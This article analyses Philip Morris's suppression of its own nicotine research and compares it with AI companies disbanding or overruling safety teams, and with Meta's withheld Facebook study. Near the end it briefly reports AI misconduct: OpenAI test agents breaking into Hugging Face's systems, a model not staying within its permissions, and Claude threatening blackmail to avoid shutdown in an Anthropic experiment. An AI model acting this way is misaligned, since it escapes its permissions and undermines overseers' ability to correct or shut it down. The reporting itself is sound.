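Steven Parrish, speaking for Philip Morris, accused DeNoble of changing his opinions. Campbell's remark about saccharin and water similarly implies that DeNoble had once grouped nicotine with harmless rewards.

DeNoble told managers in memos that a reinforcer need not be addictive. Those memos partly support the company, and a company lawyer could accurately quote them against him.

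But he repeated their main point under oath twenty years later, while testifying against the company. By then he was probably more willing to draw a conclusion from the evidence as a whole, and there was much more of it, including the Surgeon General's 1988 report. His testimony would be harder to trust if his views had not changed at all in those years.

DeNoble's testimony to Congress was mostly about events rather than his opinions. Whether managers stopped an accepted paper, for example, does not depend on what he thought about addiction in 1982 or 1994.

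#### The dispute with DuPont Merck

DeNoble worked for the chemical company DuPont from 1987, and then for DuPont Merck, the drug company formed by a merger in 1990. DuPont Merck let him go in 1992 with a small group of other employees. It accused him of a statistical error, and the accusation could have damaged his reputation as a scientist. DeNoble said he had never done the work in question, and he sued for wrongful termination.

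By his account, DuPont Merck then withdrew the accusation but argued that it needed no reason to dismiss him, because Delaware lets employers end a job at will. The withdrawal was not a ruling in his favor, but it makes the accusation poor evidence that he made the mistake. The accusation also has no bearing on letters and memos that Philip Morris wrote years earlier. Because he had fallen out with two large employers, a cautious reader might allow for some resentment of big companies in his account.

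His work after 1994 is a better reason for caution. By the time of the government's lawsuit, he was lecturing to 300,000 to 400,000 schoolchildren a year and had testified in four earlier smoking cases, only one of them at trial. After telling the story so often, he may have remembered his earlier tellings better than the events themselves. This could explain why dates differ between his accounts, and why he gave a blunter reason for the closure in court than the newspaper reported in 1994.

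#### What Mele could confirm

Mele is the best check on DeNoble's account of the episode, because he worked in the same laboratory and had built less of his career on it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Trial Record* (2004) shows that on 22 November 2004 he made two small corrections to his written statement and confirmed it under oath. Philip Morris's lawyer then said he had no questions for him, and the judge, Gladys Kessler, remarked that "everybody's mouth is hanging open".

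The lawyers' decision not to question Mele doesn't mean they agreed with him. They may have seen no advantage in having him repeat damaging evidence, and they expected to examine DeNoble later. But they gave up a chance to expose any mistakes or exaggerations in Mele's account.

One of his corrections concerned the tolerance study. Mele testified that Jim Charles had told him the company could not publish it because it showed tolerance and physical dependence, as defined in the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual*, the American Psychiatric Association's guide to mental disorders. The study measured only tolerance, so the word "dependence" presumably came from the manual's definition. This testimony is stronger evidence of motive than the comparison between the tolerance and withdrawal studies, which only supports an inference. If Mele remembered correctly, Charles said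 outright that the company could not publish the study because of its result.

Some of Mele's other testimony was second-hand. He knew about the plan to move the work to Switzerland because DeNoble had told him what Charles said. Philip Morris objected to such passages as hearsay, but Judge Kessler allowed them because the rules of evidence let employees' statements about their work be used against their employer. Her ruling let her consider the statements but did not establish that they were true. For a historian, DeNoble is still the only source for a story that Mele heard from him.

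DeNoble's main claims therefore have very different support:

| DeNoble's claim | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| He withdrew an accepted paper in 1983 | Barry, the journal's editor, recalled it |
| A company lawyer threatened action in 1986 | The lawyer's letters survive |
| The company refused to release the tolerance study | Mele heard the reason from Charles |
| Shep Pollack toured the laboratory and asked questions | Mele was present and testified about the visit |
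| Managers considered moving the work to Switzerland | Mele, who heard it from DeNoble |
| Ross Millhiser asked why he should risk a billion-dollar industry | DeNoble's recollection |
| Someone told him the work conflicted with the industry's position in litigation | DeNoble's recollection |

Most of the claims about withholding the research are near the top of the table, and those about why the laboratory closed are near the bottom. DeNoble may be right about all of them. But even a reader who distrusted him completely would have to accept that Philip Morris kept the research from being published, while the claims about why the laboratory closed depend heavily on his word.

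### The 2006 judgment

Both men testified in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering case that the Justice Department brought in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler, who decided the case without a jury, is a different person from David Kessler of the FDA, who testified for the government.

In August 2006 she ruled that the cigarette companies had broken the racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking for decades. Among other things, she found that they had falsely denied that nicotine was addictive and had suppressed research. In May 2009 a federal appeals court upheld most of her orders and her finding that the manufacturers were liable. It removed two industry bodies, the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, from the judgment and sent some details of the orders back to her.

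The judgment makes it hard to dismiss the Richmond episode as a misunderstanding over manuscript review. But the government only had to show that its case was more likely true than not, and the case covered the conduct of a whole industry over half a century. A finding that the companies suppressed research does not establish that Philip Morris closed this laboratory to suppress research.

### When Philip Morris accepted that smoking is addictive

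Philip Morris's public acceptance that smoking is addictive is best dated to 13 October 1999, when the company dropped its denial as part of a public relations campaign. Some accounts give 1997, perhaps because Liggett, a smaller manufacturer, changed its position in March of that year.

Philip Morris's parent company was still resisting in 1998, when its chairman, Geoffrey Bible, testified in Minnesota's suit against the industry. The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco head says ideas of addiction have changed* reported that he disagreed with statements in a company memo by Barbara Reuter. As the headline suggests, he could present the dispute as being about the changed meaning of "addiction". That was partly true, but medical opinion had changed long before he testified.

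In *Tobacco industry litigation position on addiction*, Henningfield, Rose and Zeller (2006) reviewed trial testimony and lawyers' opening and closing statements, and concluded that the industry's strategy on addiction had hardly changed since the early 1980s, despite the public change. They found that the industry's experts and lawyers still implied that nicotine was more like caffeine than like the drugs people usually call addictive. Henningfield was not a neutral reviewer, but the arguments he and his colleagues describe resemble Campbell's testimony in 1994.

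## Safety and ethics teams dissolved or overruled at AI companies

An internal safety team is a group of employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that an AI developer's systems could do. Some of these teams call their work ethics or responsible AI, and others study how to control systems more powerful than today's. Since 2020 Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each broken up or reorganised at least one. News reports often say that a company "disbanded" a team, but the word can cover several different things:

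- The company dissolves the team, and its members leave or lose their jobs.
- It merges the team into others. The members keep their jobs but work for managers who have other goals, such as releasing a product.
- It starves the team of staff, computing power or time while keeping it in existence.
- It overrules the team, by rejecting its advice or stopping it from publishing.

Stopping a team from publishing withholds a finding, while dissolving the team, merging it into another or denying it resources mostly ends or slows its research, as the 1984 closure did. The same team can go through several of these in turn.

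To judge whether a company broke up a team because of something the team found, a reader needs to know what the team was for, whether an unwelcome finding came before the breakup, what reason the company gave, what happened to the people and their data, and whether the finding became public. For several well-known cases, some of this information is missing.

### Google and the paper on language models

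In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who researched the social effects of AI. The team had some influence on products. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how the team stopped Gmail's suggested replies from treating engineers as men by default. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Amazon and Microsoft sold much broader services.

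That autumn Gebru, Mitchell and three colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. It was about large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. The paper reported no new experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft surveyed four risks:

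- Training the models uses a lot of energy and money.
- The training data are too large for anyone to check for racist or sexist language.
- Work on these models takes effort away from systems that might really understand language.
- People can use convincing text to deceive others.

Google had a commercial interest in the subject, because its own language model, BERT, already helped to run its search engine.

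In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Kacholia gave Gebru's manager a document listing the objections but told him to read it to Gebru rather than send it. By Gebru's account, the document included a complaint that the paper was too bleak but no specific edits. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper. She then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed it and made future reviews more open. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave after a transition. Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment would end sooner. Google maintains that Gebru resigned, but she says she was fired.

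#### Google's reasons

Jeff Dean, the head of research, explained the decision in an email to staff, which Platformer reprinted in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper ignored newer research on making language models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice when the company required two weeks, and that the paper had been submitted to a conference before the reviewers responded.

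The complaint about notice may be accurate. Simonite writes that the paper had "sailed through" internal review, and Dean acknowledged that it had been approved for submission, so their accounts differ mainly on whether that approval was premature. Gebru had told the company's publicity and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it. In her email to colleagues, which Platformer also reprinted, she said that in two months those staff had only asked her for updates.

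The complaint about missing research is a poor reason to withdraw a paper, because the authors can fix the problem by adding references. Bender told MIT Technology Review that she was open to adding some. The draft already cited 128 works, including several on smaller models and on measuring bias. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's own reviewers later accepted the paper.

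Google's official reason for stopping the paper was weak, but Simonite could not establish who had made the decision, or why. An employee familiar with Google's reviews said that research met more resistance in them the closer it got to search and advertising, which suggests a commercial motive. Others suspected that Google's other responsible-AI teams, which worked more closely with product managers, thought Gebru was intruding on their territory. Google said that managers had not been more open about their objections because they feared Gebru would circulate them inside the company.

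The order to withdraw the paper and Gebru's departure may also have had different causes. On the day she made her offer to Kacholia, Gebru emailed a list for women at Google's AI laboratory, accusing the company of silencing marginalised people and telling colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity. Kacholia cited that email when she ended Gebru's employment.

#### What came out, and what happened to the team

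*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender and Gebru, 2021) was published in March 2021, about three months after the dispute. Google was much less able to keep the work secret than Philip Morris had been, because the paper drew on published research and Bender had tenure at a university. Google's order still had some effect on the author list. The slides of a later talk of the same name (Bender, 2022) credit the Google researchers Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, whose names are not on the published paper.

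Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. According to Simonite's sources, she had used a script to collect her own notes on incidents of alleged discrimination. Google then put the Ethical AI team under an executive who was combining the company's responsible-AI groups.

The company also tightened its review of research, requiring more input from lawyers and product teams on projects about sensitive or commercial topics. Another Google researcher, Nicholas Carlini, complained that lawyers had edited a later paper on language models to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology. Such edits may do more harm than an order to withdraw a paper, because readers of the published version have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

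### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for AI. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It published tools for anticipating harm, such as a role-playing game called Judgment Call. By 2022 it was studying the risks of adding OpenAI's technology to Microsoft's products.

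That year the team wrote a memo on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. When testers typed an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, they got images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. The team warned that this could damage artists and Microsoft's brand. They proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work.

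Employees said Microsoft adopted neither proposal before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before the launch in response to the memo. Both statements could be true if Microsoft made other changes. At most, managers overruled the team on its two main recommendations.

In the same month Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the change. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were putting a lot of pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He also said the team was "evolving" rather than going away, with more of its work moving to the product teams. On 6 March 2023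 he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Microsoft said publicly that it had spent six years adding people to its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for applying its AI principles. It cut the ethics team as part of a round of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) described the team as Microsoft's central one for AI ethics, but the Office of Responsible AI continued to write the rules. Former employees argued that their team, unlike the office, had shown designers how to apply general rules to a particular product.

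The recording is better evidence of motive than the public statement because Montgomery was speaking to the people affected. But he was explaining the October cut, which came five months before Microsoft eliminated the team. Pressure to release products quickly is enough to explain that cut, and there is no evidence that the image memo contributed to it. The memo became public only because Platformer reported on it.

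### Teams that Meta and OpenAI merged into others

In September 2022 Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in products such as Facebook and Instagram. Fortune (2022) linked the decision to wider cost-cutting. A year later Meta also split up its Responsible AI team. According to Verdict, most members moved to the division developing generative AI products, and the rest to the one building AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said that Meta still prioritized safe AI and that the change would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs".

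Meta's explanation is vague, but no known finding by the Responsible AI team gives reason to doubt it. Moving safety researchers into product teams could help, because they may learn about problems earlier and find it easier to get them fixed. It could also leave them reporting to someone whose main goal is to release the product. The effect at Meta would depend on who could delay a release, which the company's statement did not address.

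#### Superalignment

OpenAI has broken up three teams since 2024. It announced the best known of them, Superalignment, in July 2023, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but Fortune (2024) reported in May that the team never received it. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so a shortage limits what they can learn.

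Sutskever and Leike resigned on 14 May 2024. Within days, Quartz reported, OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded their team and said other research groups would take over its work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a complaint about the company's priorities rather than about a result it had withheld.

OpenAI told Axios that it had begun to merge the team into the rest of its research "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). If so, the resignations cannot have started the process, though OpenAI may have expected them. Sutskever was on the board that briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, and Fortune (2024) noted that Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman returned. The team was probably in trouble whatever its research showed, because its leader had fallen out with Altman.

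Later that May, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations about its projects. The committee could not replace Superalignment, whose job was to do research. Fortune (2024) nevertheless described the committee as a new team, led by Altman, with the same charge as the one he had dismantled.

OpenAI was also losing safety researchers one at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that the company had gone from about 30 to about 16 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He described the departures as individual decisions to leave. A company can lose much of its ability to study safety this way without announcing that it has closed a team.

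#### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised executives on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could manage much more capable AI. He left in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either.

Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this finding, though it looks like the kind of unwelcome finding that might lead a company to close a team. He was describing readiness at that moment, and said whether OpenAI was on track to be ready in time was a separate question. He had already told the executives and the board what he thought was missing. He also wrote that OpenAI was still an exciting place to work and encouraged people to take jobs there.

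However, limits on publishing were one of his reasons for leaving. So many people at OpenAI reviewed its publications that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He considered some restrictions reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but the restrictions had become too much for him. He did not name any result that OpenAI had stopped him from publishing. He also left because he wanted more independence and thought he had done much of what he set out to do.

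OpenAI broke up the team as Brundage left. He does not say whether it would have done so if he had stayed. The team's economists moved to the company's new chief economist, and the others went to several teams. Brundage was handing some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new team called Mission Alignment. Fortune (2024), which reported the change, also cited sources who said staff had only nine days to test the safety of an earlier model, GPT-4o. Even a safety team with enough people can miss problems if it has too little time.

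OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist". The team was meant to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so it may not have been a safety team in the strict sense. Çıtak's (2026) headline, *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, probably makes it sound more like one than it was.

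The team still matters here because it had inherited some of AGI Readiness's projects. A company that merges a team can truthfully say the work will continue elsewhere. If it then breaks up the receiving team too, an outsider has to follow the work through two reorganisations to find out whether anyone is still doing it. It is unclear what happened to the projects Brundage handed over.

The following table compares the six main AI cases:

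| Team | What it was for | Unwelcome finding beforehand | Company's reason | People and work | Did the finding come out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ethical AI (2020–21) | Research on the social effects of AI | A paper on the risks of language models | The paper missed relevant research and reached reviewers late | Both leaders left; the team joined a larger group | Yes, in March 2021 |
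| Microsoft, ethics and society (2022–23) | Applying AI principles to products | A memo on the image generator, with no known link to the cuts | Other staff were now responsible for this work | Most moved in October 2022; Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023 | Only through the press |
| Meta, Responsible AI (2023) | Making Meta's AI safer | None known | The change would help the work grow | Most moved to generative AI, others to infrastructure | No finding known |
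| OpenAI, Superalignment (2024) | Research on controlling very capable AI | None known | Closer integration with other research | Both leaders resigned; other groups took over the work | No finding known |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness (2024) | Advice on preparing for AGI | Its leader judged that OpenAI was not ready | Unclear | Staff and projects went to several teams | Yes, when its leader left |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment (2026) | Promoting the company's mission | None known | Unclear | Seven staff moved; the leader took a new role | No finding known |

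Only Google clearly tried to stop a particular piece of work from appearing under its name. The "none known" entries in the table don't rule out suppression at other companies, because a successfully suppressed finding would produce the same entry. Much less is known about what happened to these teams' data than about where the employees went.

### Meta's research on social media

The closest parallels to the Philip Morris laboratory involve products other than AI models. In a November 2025 court filing, lawyers for US school districts accused Meta of stopping an internal study of Facebook because its results were bad for the company. The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025) describes the filing and Meta's reply.

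In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with Nielsen, a survey firm, on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. After a week without it, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and were less inclined to compare themselves with others. According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the results. Staff explained internally that negative news coverage of the company had influenced the participants.

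According to the filing, some employees rejected this explanation. One insisted that the results were valid, and TechSpot reports that employees in internal discussions compared Meta's handling of the data with the tobacco industry's efforts to obscure the harm of cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, and Fast Company quotes their claim in the filing that "Meta lied to Congress about what it knew."

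#### Meta's defence

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they have read that Facebook makes people unhappy, they may report feeling better because they expect to. Researchers cannot easily rule this out, because there is no placebo version of giving up Facebook. According to Legal Reader, Stone described Mercury as a pilot to find out whether the researchers could overcome these "expectation effects" before a larger study. He said the work ended because they could not.

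This is a better scientific reason than the one Google gave for withdrawing the language-model paper, because missing references are easy to add, while researchers can't easily hide from people whether they are using Facebook. If Meta's researchers had decided in advance to continue only if the pilot overcame this problem, they had good reason to stop when it failed. A plan written before the results came in would be strong evidence for Meta. It would also help to know whether Meta applied the same standard to studies with results it liked.

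Even if Meta's objection is right, it better explains why the company ended the study than why it kept the results secret. Meta could have published them with a warning about expectation effects. Meta could defend its statement to Congress by arguing that a flawed study gave it no reliable way to measure harm. If most of the participants were adults, the study would also have shown little about teenage girls. But a reader of the statement would probably not have guessed that Meta had tried to measure Facebook's effect on mental health and got a worrying result.

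The documents behind the filing were not public when the accusation appeared, and Meta had asked the court to strike them. Stone said the lawyers had relied on "cherry-picked quotes" and objected to how much material they wanted to unseal. At the time, nobody outside the case could check whether the quotations were representative. The Philip Morris case is easier to judge because many of the company's memos are now public in full.

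#### Other testimony and the 2026 verdicts

Former Meta researchers made similar accusations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about studies of children who used the company's virtual-reality headsets. Meta denied suppressing that research. In August 2026 a former researcher told a Tennessee jury that the company had unethically suppressed and interfered with internal research on users' experience (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). Several witnesses making related claims are more persuasive than one, but each could still be wrong about why managers acted.

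Two juries had already decided against Meta that March. In New Mexico, jurors found that the company had broken a state consumer protection law, and the penalty was $375 million. The state had accused Meta of hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about the platforms' effects on children's mental health (AP, 2026). A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

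The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to withheld research than the Los Angeles verdict, because concealment was part of the state's case. The Los Angeles jury could find the companies negligent without deciding that they had hidden anything. Neither verdict establishes why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

### When OpenAI acted on or published bad news

AI companies sometimes act on unwelcome findings. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so this is good evidence that an internal test can still change a major decision there. It also shows that the company still had some way to test for danger after losing three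 specialised teams, though those teams might have found different problems.

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI also published a report on a serious failure involving its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a group of the agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their own reports on the same day as OpenAI.

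OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret, because Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible. But only OpenAI had the full records of what the agents had done during the test. Readers could compare the company's account with the outside reports.

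## Does the tobacco case carry over to AI safety teams?

Philip Morris kept two of its own scientists quiet for about ten years. Anyone who cites this as a warning about AI developers is arguing from analogy, which means expecting something in one case because it happened in a similar one. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The rat laboratory's findings threatened Philip Morris.
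2. Philip Morris controlled the laboratory's budget, its data and what its scientists could publish.
3. Philip Morris used that control to keep findings from the public.
4. AI developers have the same control over their internal safety teams, and similar reasons to use it.
5. Therefore AI developers can silence those teams in the same way.

The tobacco case supports the claim that a company can suppress unwelcome findings by closing the team that produced them. People often go further and conclude that closing a safety team is evidence that the team found something unwelcome, or even that AI developers generally suppress such findings. The tobacco case gives little help in judging any particular closure, and it cannot show what AI developers generally do.

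An analogy only has to hold for the features that matter to its conclusion. An employer's power to stop a researcher from publishing does not depend on what the product does, so the tobacco case can be relevant here even if the products differ. Tews (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, gives good reasons not to treat cigarettes and social media alike. Social media carries speech that the US constitution protects, has real benefits, and is mostly accused of harming mental health, while smoking causes fatal disease. The British anti-smoking charity ASH makes a similar distinction in *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), accepting comparisons between the two industries' lobbying and conflicts of interest but seeing little use in ranking their harms.

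### Objections to the premises

A result is more dangerous in court when it comes from the defendant's own laboratory, because it also shows what the defendant knew. Philip Morris's own nicotine research could therefore threaten the company even though other laboratories had already published evidence that animals will take nicotine. This applies to AI developers too. If an academic discovers that a model gives dangerous advice, the developer can say that it didn't know, unless its own safety team had reported the problem six months earlier.

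Philip Morris's control was also incomplete. DeNoble and Mele gave two talks and published one paper without permission. But the company only needed to keep the evidence away from juries and the public during the lawsuits, and it managed that until well after the Cipollone verdict in 1988.

Nobody has established why Philip Morris closed the laboratory, but the third premise doesn't depend on the closure. Managers also made the scientists withdraw an accepted paper and refused to release the tolerance study, and those two decisions are enough to support the premise.

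The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because it concerns companies whose files are still mostly private. AI researchers seem much harder to silence than DeNoble was. The October 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* lists several who left and then spoke out. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who quit the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions.

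However, people who leave can take their opinions with them but not the models, computing power or test records. If speaking freely can cost a researcher millions of dollars, the employer also has considerable power over those who stay. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, another essay from that month, discusses interviews with people from AI companies about the risk of human extinction. Most were former employees, which the essay attributes to current staff facing cultural pressure not to talk about the subject and sometimes lacking permission, especially at Anthropic. This may be right, but employees who are less worried are also more likely to stay and less likely to volunteer for an interview about extinction.

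#### Do AI developers have similar reasons?

Philip Morris mainly feared lawsuits. AI developers face them too, and some also worry about how much their shares will sell for. According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), investors expect both companies to go public, and a bad finding about a leading product could lower the price.

Companies may also stay silent because of their customers. Fortune (2026) compared AI companies with airlines, which learned that voicing a fear about their own product did more damage than saying nothing. The article acknowledges that public warnings by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, impressed engineers, investors and business customers, but argues that these people would probably have trusted him anyway.

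Meta, which develops AI as well as social media, provides the most direct evidence that such motives can affect internal research. The newsletter After Babel describes testimony that lawyers in Meta's research teams demanded the destruction of findings they considered too sensitive. In a separate case in October 2025, Yvonne Williams, a judge in Washington, applied the crime-fraud exception to Meta. This exception removes confidentiality between lawyers and clients when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. The evidence concerns social media and does not show that Meta treats its AI safety research the same way.

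Accounts differ on what a Meta employee said when comparing Project Mercury, the company's Facebook study, with tobacco research. Fast Company describes the employee as saying that burying the research was no different from what tobacco companies did, while Carrier Management (2025) describes a worry about keeping quiet. In Firstpost's longer quotation, the employee asks whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies if "the results are bad and we don't publish and they leak". The question shows that someone inside the company thought Meta might not publish bad results. It is not an admission that Meta had buried anything, because it is about appearances and the employee may have asked it before the results were clear.

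### Outside researchers and company money

Withholding a paper does less harm if other people can make the same discovery. In 1983 only a few laboratories studied whether animals would take nicotine, whereas thousands of researchers outside the big AI companies now study AI. If one developer keeps quiet about a hazard, university researchers may discover it soon afterwards.

How much this helps depends on how independent the outside researchers are. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with that of cigarette companies. It identifies four aims in the tobacco industry's funding: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics who could be useful. It argues that technology companies' money can serve the same aims.

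To measure this funding, the two brothers looked up computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They found 49 who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, and could establish for 33 of them whether they had ever received a grant or award from a big technology company. Nineteen of the 33, or 58 per cent, had received one. When the brothers also counted past jobs at these companies and company funding for graduate study, the total rose to 32 of the 33.

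The money is widespread, but these numbers don't show that companies singled out their critics. Among all AI professors with known funding, 48 of 83 (also 58 per cent) had received such grants or awards. *The paper has been very divisive* (Williams, 2021) reported that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty in the survey were "looking to Big Tech for money", but many had received it in the past, and the percentage leaves out those whose funding was unknown.

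Abdalla and Abdalla did not claim that technology companies were trying to corrupt research. They pointed out that the tobacco industry's intentions became clear only when litigation opened its files, and nobody had similar files from technology companies. They called their own analogy "polarizing and imperfect", but used it partly because academics who saw no problem with technology money thought more critically about that money once tobacco came up. The analogy may be an effective way to start an argument, but a reader's dislike of cigarette companies is not evidence about Google's conduct.

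Other writers have disagreed about how far to take the comparison:

- One academic conference rejected the brothers' paper as "conspiratorial", according to Williams.
- Frank Pasquale, a law professor, told The Register (2021) that the comparison had some merit because both industries had exploited scientific uncertainty.
- Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook* (2023) extended the comparison to the academic allies of AI companies that were lobbying against regulation.
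- Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, goes furthest. She writes that the AI industry is "no different" and that there is much to suggest it is knowingly misleading people.

Most of these comparisons concern the industry's funding of outside scientists through the Council for Tobacco Research, often for work that had little to do with smoking. DeNoble and Mele, by contrast, were employees at the Richmond laboratory, and Philip Morris already had their results. Evidence that companies influence outside research therefore does not show that they silence their own staff, but it does weaken the assumption that universities will discover whatever companies withhold.

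In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) applies the tobacco comparison to safety research inside AI companies. She argues that these companies do a large share of this research and have become increasingly secretive about the results since 2020. But competition also became much stronger in those years, so a company might hide its methods from rivals without having any hazard to conceal.

### Developers that publicise the danger

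At first glance, the tobacco comparison looks absurd, because cigarette companies spent decades denying that smoking was dangerous, whereas the heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology might kill everyone. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) mentions that Sam Altman of OpenAI puts the probability at about 2 per cent and Amodei puts it at 25 per cent, though Amodei's figure also covers outcomes short of extinction.

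Some critics think AI companies' warnings about future catastrophes are a tactic. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts them with the strategy that tobacco executives adopted in December 1953, which was to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that AI companies use the warnings to distract from current problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press, citing military uses of AI as a danger that gets less attention.

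Even so, the warnings are probably sincere. Astral Codex Ten points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and that Altman wrote about it in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI. Many researchers with no company to promote are worried too. The essay cites a survey in which over half of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Smith, who uses a chart from the same group of researchers, puts the share at about a third, probably because the questions were worded differently.

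But a sincere general warning does not guarantee that a developer will publish a particular result, because a chief executive may fear future AI and still have a commercial reason to keep quiet about a test of a model the company is selling now. Kayser-Bril gives an example of the two attitudes coexisting. In court in March 2026, experts from Meta and YouTube still argued that the evidence against the companies' existing products was too weak.

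Developers also publish specific bad results, which is better evidence against the tobacco comparison. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Anthropic researchers put the company's model Claude in charge of email at a fictional company. The emails revealed that the fictional company was about to shut Claude down and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. Claude wrote to him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic made this public, and also disclosed that criminals and state-backed hackers had used Claude.

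Philip Morris never published DeNoble's results as Anthropic did those of its blackmail experiment. Still, Anthropic's results were not the most damaging kind to publish. It reported that almost all the popular models it tested from other companies also attempted blackmail, so the results did not make its own product look worse than its competitors'. It also reported that, after some changes, Claude no longer attempted blackmail in the test. A harder test of a developer's openness would be whether it published a serious fault that only its own model had and that nobody knew how to fix.

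### Differences in the work itself

Philip Morris hired DeNoble to help develop a product, so the evidence on addiction was a by-product. An AI safety team's job is to find hazards, so its managers should expect bad news. Anthropic, for example, had about 60 research teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects when CBS News visited. An AI developer is therefore less likely to close a safety team over a single bad result than a cigarette company is to close a product laboratory.

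A product laboratory can make money for its company. DeNoble's might have led to a new kind of cigarette, but Philip Morris closed it anyway. A safety team may have no product to offer when managers want to cut spending, which makes it easier to close for reasons unrelated to its findings.

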